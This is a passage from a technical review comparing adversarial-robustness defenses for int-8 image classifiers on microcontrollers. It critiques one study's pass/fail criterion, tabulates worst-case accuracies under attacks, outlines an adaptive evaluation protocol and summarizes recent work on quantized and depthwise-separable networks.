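Costa and Pinto's 20-point criterion for success does not account for how well the network did under the same attack without the defense. The undefended int-8 CIFAR-10 network passes three of the seven tests, as many as the PGD-trained one.

With a sharp threshold, a tiny difference can also count as a failure. The PGD-trained coffee network scored 76.9% under AutoAttack, just below its threshold of 77%. That gap would amount to fewer than two images even if the test had used all 1,747 images in the dataset.

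A 20-point drop in accuracy also means different things on different tasks. Random guessing gives 50% on person detection, so a 20-point drop from 91% removes about half of the detector's advantage over guessing. On CIFAR-10 and coffee, a 20-point drop removes only slightly more than a quarter of that advantage.

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the lowest score is a better guide to security than the number of successes. The next table ranks the int-8 networks in three ways. "Equal limits" is the lower of the scores under AutoAttack and the L-infinity version of Square. It excludes the L2 version, which exceeded its own limit on several integer networks.

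| Defense | CIFAR-10, tests passed | CIFAR-10, worst attack | CIFAR-10, equal limits | Coffee, tests passed | Coffee, worst attack | Coffee, equal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 7 | 5.6% | 9.8% | 1 of 7 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| PGD training | 3 of 7 | 13.0% | 73.2% | 1 of 7 | 1.5% | 76.9% |
| Sinkhorn training | 2 of 7 | 10.0% | 72.3% | 2 of 7 | 3.0% | 75.5% |
| Distillation | 4 of 7 | 3.0% | 65.7% | 3 of 7 | 2.0% | 91.8% |
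| Feature squeezing | 7 of 7 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 1 of 7 | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| PixelDefend | 4 of 7 | 37.5% | 55.2% | not run | not run | not run |

Every training-based defense scored lowest against GeoDA or Boundary, which had no distortion limit. These scores make the defenses look nearly useless, but they are weak evidence because an attack with no limit can eventually replace the image with one from another class. GeoDA's examples for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an average L2 distortion of 5.12, about three times that of changing every pixel value by 8/255.

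With equal limits, PGD training moves to first place on CIFAR-10 and scores far above feature squeezing on coffee. Distillation scores 91.8% on coffee, but Carlini-Wagner reduced the same network to 5.0%. The largest change Carlini-Wagner made to each image averaged about 0.01, close to AutoAttack's limit of 0.009, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples of roughly the size it was allowed to use. A limit alone is therefore not enough, because a worst-case score is only meaningful if at least one of the attacks works against the defense.

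### A rough comparison using attacks aimed at each defense

Studies that attacked each defended system measured the L2 distortion needed to fool a network with and without the defense, which allows an approximate comparison of the two families. All the figures below are for full-precision CIFAR-10 networks.

| Defense | Study and attack | Undefended | Defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 median smoothing | He and colleagues, Carlini-Wagner | 0.214 | 0.205 | none |
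| Detector with 3-bit rounding and smoothing | He and colleagues, Carlini-Wagner | 0.214 | 0.601 | 2.8 times |
| Distillation | Carlini and Wagner, own attack | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.8 times |
| Distillation | Costa and Pinto, DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.1 times |
| PGD training | Costa and Pinto, Carlini-Wagner (L-infinity) | 0.26 | 0.66 | 2.5 times |
| PGD training | Costa and Pinto, Boundary | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.3 times |
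| PGD training | Costa and Pinto, DeepFool | 0.08 | 0.42 | 5.3 times |

PGD training does better than the squeezing detector under two of its three attacks and about as well under the third. The networks and attacks differ, so the ratios are only a rough guide. The comparison also favors squeezing, because the detector rounds more coarsely than the 4-bit squeezer in the microcontroller study and rejects suspicious images instead of only cleaning them. Median smoothing alone, which is effectively all the int-8 coffee network received, has no measurable benefit here.

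For PixelDefend, the gap is wider. It kept 9% accuracy under an adaptive attack, whereas adversarial training kept 47% in a later evaluation.

A direct test on int-8 networks would not require new methods. For each defense, a researcher could:

1. Choose several L-infinity limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels, and use the same test images throughout.
2. Attack the complete int-8 system with PGD, using approximate gradients for the rounding and for any filter or purifier.
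3. Run Square and a label-only attack on the same system within the same limits.
4. Add the old examples, in case the new attacks fail.
5. Count an image as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under every attack.

The undefended int-8 network should go through the same steps, since some of its apparent robustness also comes from masking. Much of the preparation is already done, because Costa and Pinto have published their code and other materials.

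### Do the two families work better together?

Costa and Pinto suggest that combining PGD or Sinkhorn training with feature squeezing could give a robust system with probably insignificant overhead. If the two defenses' losses in clean accuracy are additive, the int-8 CIFAR-10 network would score about 77% on clean images, compared with 87.5% without defenses.

Whether the robustness gains from PGD training and the squeezer add up depends on which part of the squeezer the developer uses. Median smoothing is compatible with PGD training. If no pixel value changes by more than 0.008, no median does either, so the network still receives perturbations no larger than those it trained on.

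Rounding the input to 4 bits can enlarge an attacker's changes beyond the limit used in training. An attacker who may change each value by two levels can push any value within two levels of a rounding cutoff across it. If brightness values are evenly spread, about 23% of them are that close to a cutoff. Each value that crosses jumps by 17 levels, or 0.067, which is eight times the training limit. A median filter after the rounding removes isolated jumps, but an attacker can choose neighbouring pixels that jump together.

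The developer could avoid the mismatch by including the squeezer in the training loop and using the straight-through estimator for the rounding. Otherwise, the combination looks unpromising against an attacker who knows about it. Median smoothing is compatible with the training but added no robustness in the adaptive tests by He and colleagues. Rounding forced the attacker to make larger changes, but it exposes the network to perturbations that were absent from its training.

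He and colleagues also found that combining weak defenses does not necessarily produce a strong one. Their attack used less distortion to defeat rounding and smoothing combined than to defeat rounding alone. A combination helps only if the attacker needs a clearly larger perturbation to defeat both parts than to defeat the stronger one alone. If the same perturbation defeats both, the weaker part only adds overhead.

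Tests with non-adaptive attacks can also overstate the benefit of combining defenses. PixelDefend and adversarial training worked much better together in the original tests, but PixelDefend added nothing once an attack accounted for it.

The best evidence for combining defenses comes from two training-based methods. Adding Defensive Quantization, by Lin and colleagues, to PGD training raised accuracy by 6 points under a direct attack that accounted for the rounding, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. However, the gain was measured on a large network with 1-bit activations, and PGD training provided most of the robustness. According to Costa and Pinto, Lin and colleagues also combined their method with feature squeezing.

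### Recent studies

No published study appears to have compared both families on int-8 networks with adaptive attacks. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of this comparison.

On larger hardware, purification can now compete with adversarial training. *NADD* (2026), a diffusion purifier that uses much more noise than earlier ones, reports 44.23% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, which it describes as a record for both diffusion purification and adversarial training. The method adds random sampling to an already long chain of denoising steps, so its score depends heavily on how well the attack handles randomness. Ordinary microcontrollers cannot run the diffusion model it needs.

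Research on quantized networks has mostly developed new training methods. *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents a compact network designed to resist attacks on small devices. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* tested ImageNet networks at several bit-widths against FGSM, PGD, FGSM with momentum, and AutoAttack. It found that low precision weakens these pixel-level attacks but not adversarial patches. Guesmi and colleagues add that existing defenses either fit one quantization setting too closely or fail to stop patches that transfer between bit-widths. A comparison limited to small pixel changes would therefore miss patches, which neither family, as tested on microcontrollers, was designed to stop.

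In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers had established pre-processing defenses on residual and Inception-type networks, whereas most small devices run depthwise-separable networks, which filter each channel separately before mixing them. They used FGSM to test six pre-processing defenses on both kinds of network and found that pre-processing fails to restore the correct predictions on the depthwise-separable ones.

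This may be another reason why feature squeezing worked on CIFAR-10 and failed on coffee. The CIFAR-10 network in the microcontroller study is residual, while the coffee network is depthwise-separable. The two tests also differed in filter settings, image size and attack limit, so it is unknown how much the architecture contributed. The person detector is also depthwise-separable and scored very well with squeezing, but those scores are too doubtful to rule out architecture as a cause.

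Mukta and colleagues also found that pre-processing often changed the predictions for clean images but left those for attacked images largely the same. They propose using this difference to detect attacks. Xu and colleagues' detector does the opposite, treating a large change after squeezing as a sign of an attack. On a network that behaves as Mukta and colleagues describe, it would tend to flag clean images and miss attacked ones. A developer would therefore have to measure which predictions change more on the actual network before setting a threshold.
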